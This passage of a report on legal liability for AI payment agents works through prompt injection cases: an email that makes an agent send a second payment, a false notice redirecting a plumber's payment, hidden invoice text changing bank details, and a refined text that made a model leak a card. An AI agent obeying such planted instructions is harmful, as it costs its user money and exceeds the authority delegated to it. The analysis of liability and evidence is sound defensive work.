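Ana would find it hard to lose 480 euros, but a million customers could share her loss without noticing. Banks or insurers could therefore refund victims at once and leave the question of blame for later. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a version of this in which every agent must carry liability insurance. The insurer pays the victim and then seeks repayment from whoever was liable. The paper also suggests that agents could post cryptocurrency as collateral, although a fixed deposit would cover little of the loss if many victims claimed at once.

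The main objection to insurance is that many customers could suffer losses at once. At the same invented loss rate, an insurer with a million customers would expect 5,000 losses a year, costing 2.4 million euros. If the losses were independent, the number would usually stay within about 140 of that. But customers of one provider share a model. If someone found a wording that worked on 10% of them, the insurer would face 100,000 losses costing 48 million euros, twenty times the yearly average. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) calls this accumulation risk. The worry is realistic, because in the shopping tests by Louck and colleagues, a single refined text made one model leak a stranger's card in 90% of trials.

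Full refunds may also make users and providers careless. An insurer can limit this by charging more to providers with weak defences and leaving users to cover a small part of each loss.

### The positions applied to Ana's payments

| Who answers | Case A: second payment to X | Case B: plumber's money goes to X |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ana loses 480 euros, though she asked for only one payment | Ana loses 480 euros and still has to pay the plumber |
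| Provider | It refunds her, because an email should not have been able to start a payment | It refunds her under strict liability; under negligence, only if it should have checked the changed account |
| Email service | It pays a share if it missed hidden text that it could have filtered | It pays nothing, because the lie looked like ordinary email |
| Bank or insurer | It refunds her and seeks the money from the provider or the holder of account X | The same, perhaps minus a small share if she approved the payment |

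The provider has the weakest excuse in case A, because Ana's request contained only one payment and designs that fix the plan beforehand can prevent a second. Responsibility is more divided in case B. The provider could have shown her both account numbers, the bank could have compared the payee's name, and she could have called the plumber if either had warned her. Refunding her quickly and then dividing the cost between the companies would suit this case better than looking for a single culprit.

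### A stolen credential or a tricked customer?

Payment rules already cover thieves who steal passwords and fraudsters who talk customers into sending money. A prompt injection attack on an agent resembles both. Eliaszadeh, the lawyer Jaupi interviewed, thinks a court might treat it like the theft of a customer's login details, which would make the payment unauthorised. The counterargument is that the customer deliberately gave those details to the agent.

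Case A resembles theft in the way that matters most to a victim, since a stranger used Ana's authority to make a payment she never wanted. The mechanics are less similar. A thief with a password can log in at any time and try anything the account allows, while the stranger never held the agent's key and depended on a model that might have ignored the email. Giving Ana's agent a new key would also not help in the way that changing a stolen password does, because the agent would be just as likely to follow the instructions in the next email.

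Case B looks more like a fraud in which a customer is tricked into paying, because Ana wanted to pay and a lie changed where the money went. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of such frauds, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that these rules might indicate how regulators would approach payments by agents. Making the receiving firm share the cost makes sense here, because it opened account X and may know who owns it.

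But the false notice deceived the agent, not Ana. The UK rules cover fraudsters who "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and the agent is not a consumer. Coyle (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, points out that ideas like deception and reasonable care were made for human behaviour and are awkward to apply when an AI is deceived. The comparison would fit much better if Ana had seen the false notice and approved the payment herself.

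A hypothetical case in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the London security think tank RUSI in December 2026, combines features of cases A and B. A small business lets an agent settle invoices below £1,000, and hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to use new bank details. The text is a command, as in case A, but it redirects a payment the owner wanted, as in case B. RUSI observes that such a payment may be too authorised to fall under the rules on unauthorised payments and involve too little human action to fall under the rules on tricked customers. The owner could then get less protection than a customer who was robbed or deceived, despite being no more at fault.

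One way to choose between the analogies is to ask whether the customer wanted any payment at all. The case is closer to theft if the stranger's text started the payment, and closer to deception if the text only changed the recipient or amount. This matches the distinction Santos-Grueiro draws between influencing the decision to make a call and influencing a single field. RUSI adds that the customer's consent may be narrower than it looks, since permission to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts does not cover choosing new recipients. On that view, even the payment in case B could be unauthorised if Ana had limited her agent to saved payees.

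### What should shift the burden of proof?

The outcome of a dispute can depend on proof even when everyone agrees about the rule. Lawyers separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the court. Ana might have to persuade the court that she didn't ask for the payment to X, while the provider would have to produce the agent's records. This division suits disputes about agents, because the provider usually has the context and the user does not.

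A signature alone should shift very little. Once Ana's agent has decided on a payment, it signs the order whether the idea came from her or from the stranger, so

Pr(valid signature | stranger's idea) / Pr(valid signature | Ana's idea) ≈ 1.

Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds. The signature does help the bank show that the order came from Ana's agent and not from a forger. Murdoch and Anderson similarly argue in *Security Protocols and Evidence* that repeating a bank's normal checks on a disputed card payment adds little, because the bank already ran them before the payment went through. They call for evidence that survives when the main system fails, and for a security check that the bank uses only in disputes.

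A signed scope can shift the burden further, onto either the provider or the user. If Ana signed a limit of 1,000 euros and the agent paid 5,000, the provider should have to explain why. If she signed a list of payees that included X, the burden of explaining a payment to X would fall on her. A payment within a broad scope is much weaker evidence that she authorised it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that someone who gives an agent £100 a month has not specifically authorised any single payment.

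*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling agents' transactions, uses a phone charger purchase to illustrate the problem. The user signs a $60 spending limit and a list of approved merchants. The agent buys a charger for $45 from one of them, and every signature is valid, but the charger doesn't meet the task the user delegated. The card network sees a valid transaction, and the merchant sees a completed order. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) likewise treats signed mandates as strong evidence of the facts they contain, but not as strong evidence that the cart matched the request. *RAILS* would grade the evidence and refuse to settle a significant sum if the grade fell below a minimum. A bank could apply the same idea by requiring more evidence than an agent's signature for a first payment to a new account.

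A trace that leads to the stranger's email is enough evidence to require a response from the provider. It should not settle the dispute, because tracing tools sometimes pick the wrong text and an honest invoice can influence a payment as strongly as a fraudulent one. Who ran the trace also matters, because Ana's expert cannot check a result that depends on a provider's secret scoring model.

A plan fixed by the user is stronger evidence in case A than in case B. If the provider recorded a program with one payment before the agent opened the inbox, and the agent then made two, the provider has to explain the second. If the program contained both payments, Ana would need to show that it didn't match her request or that she had not set the plan. In case B, the program shows only that she wanted to pay the plumber and that the account number came from an email. It doesn't change who has to prove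 whether someone should have checked that number.

The exact wording of a rule on evidence can matter. Murdoch and Anderson compare a 2005 draft of the EU's payment rules with the version that passed in 2007. Under the draft, a bank's record that a customer's card or code had been used was not sufficient "of itself" to prove that the customer had authorised a payment. In the final text, it was "not necessarily" sufficient, so a court could sometimes accept the record alone. They connect the change with a submission from Barclays, which did not want its records to lose weight as evidence.

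### The incentive not to keep records

The records that could clear Ana may also incriminate the provider that keeps them. Suppose that a full record would show the provider to be at fault with probability q, and that without a record it would lose the dispute with probability r. If the loss is L and the cost of record-keeping is c per dispute, the provider saves money by keeping records only if

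qL + c < rL, or r > q + c/L.

With L = 480 euros, c = 20 euros and q = 0.3, the provider will keep records only if r, the share of disputes it expects to lose without them, is above 34%. If Ana has to prove everything, r may be 5%, and the provider does better to record nothing. If a court assumes that a missing record would have favoured Ana, r rises towards 1, and good records become the provider's best defence. Goodwin's advice to record what users reviewed fits this reasoning.

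A provider with a general duty to keep logs could still delete the damaging ones after a complaint. Sending the bank a hash of the logs with each payment would expose the deletion. It would also protect the provider from a customer who plants an email in their own inbox after the payment.

In *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, individual practitioner Erik P argues that logging does not ensure accountability, because ordinary logs show what happened but not who authorised it or who accepted liability. Erik P proposes that software check a credential naming the responsible parties before an agent can act, and that each action leave a signed receipt with hashes of the inputs that influenced it. Ana would not have to search the supply chain for a responsible company, because the credential would already name one. But the receipts would leave out the model's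 reasoning, which AgentTracer uses to find planted text, and the software would still have to work out which inputs had influenced the action.

*Acting with AI* (2026) favours judging fault where a court can reconstruct how a person and an AI planned an action together, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better where the evidence to do so is unavailable. Strict liability would also weaken the incentive to destroy records. A provider that must refund Ana's 480 euros whether or not it was at fault can't avoid paying by deleting the log, and may need the log to recover the money from the stranger or from the company that built the model.
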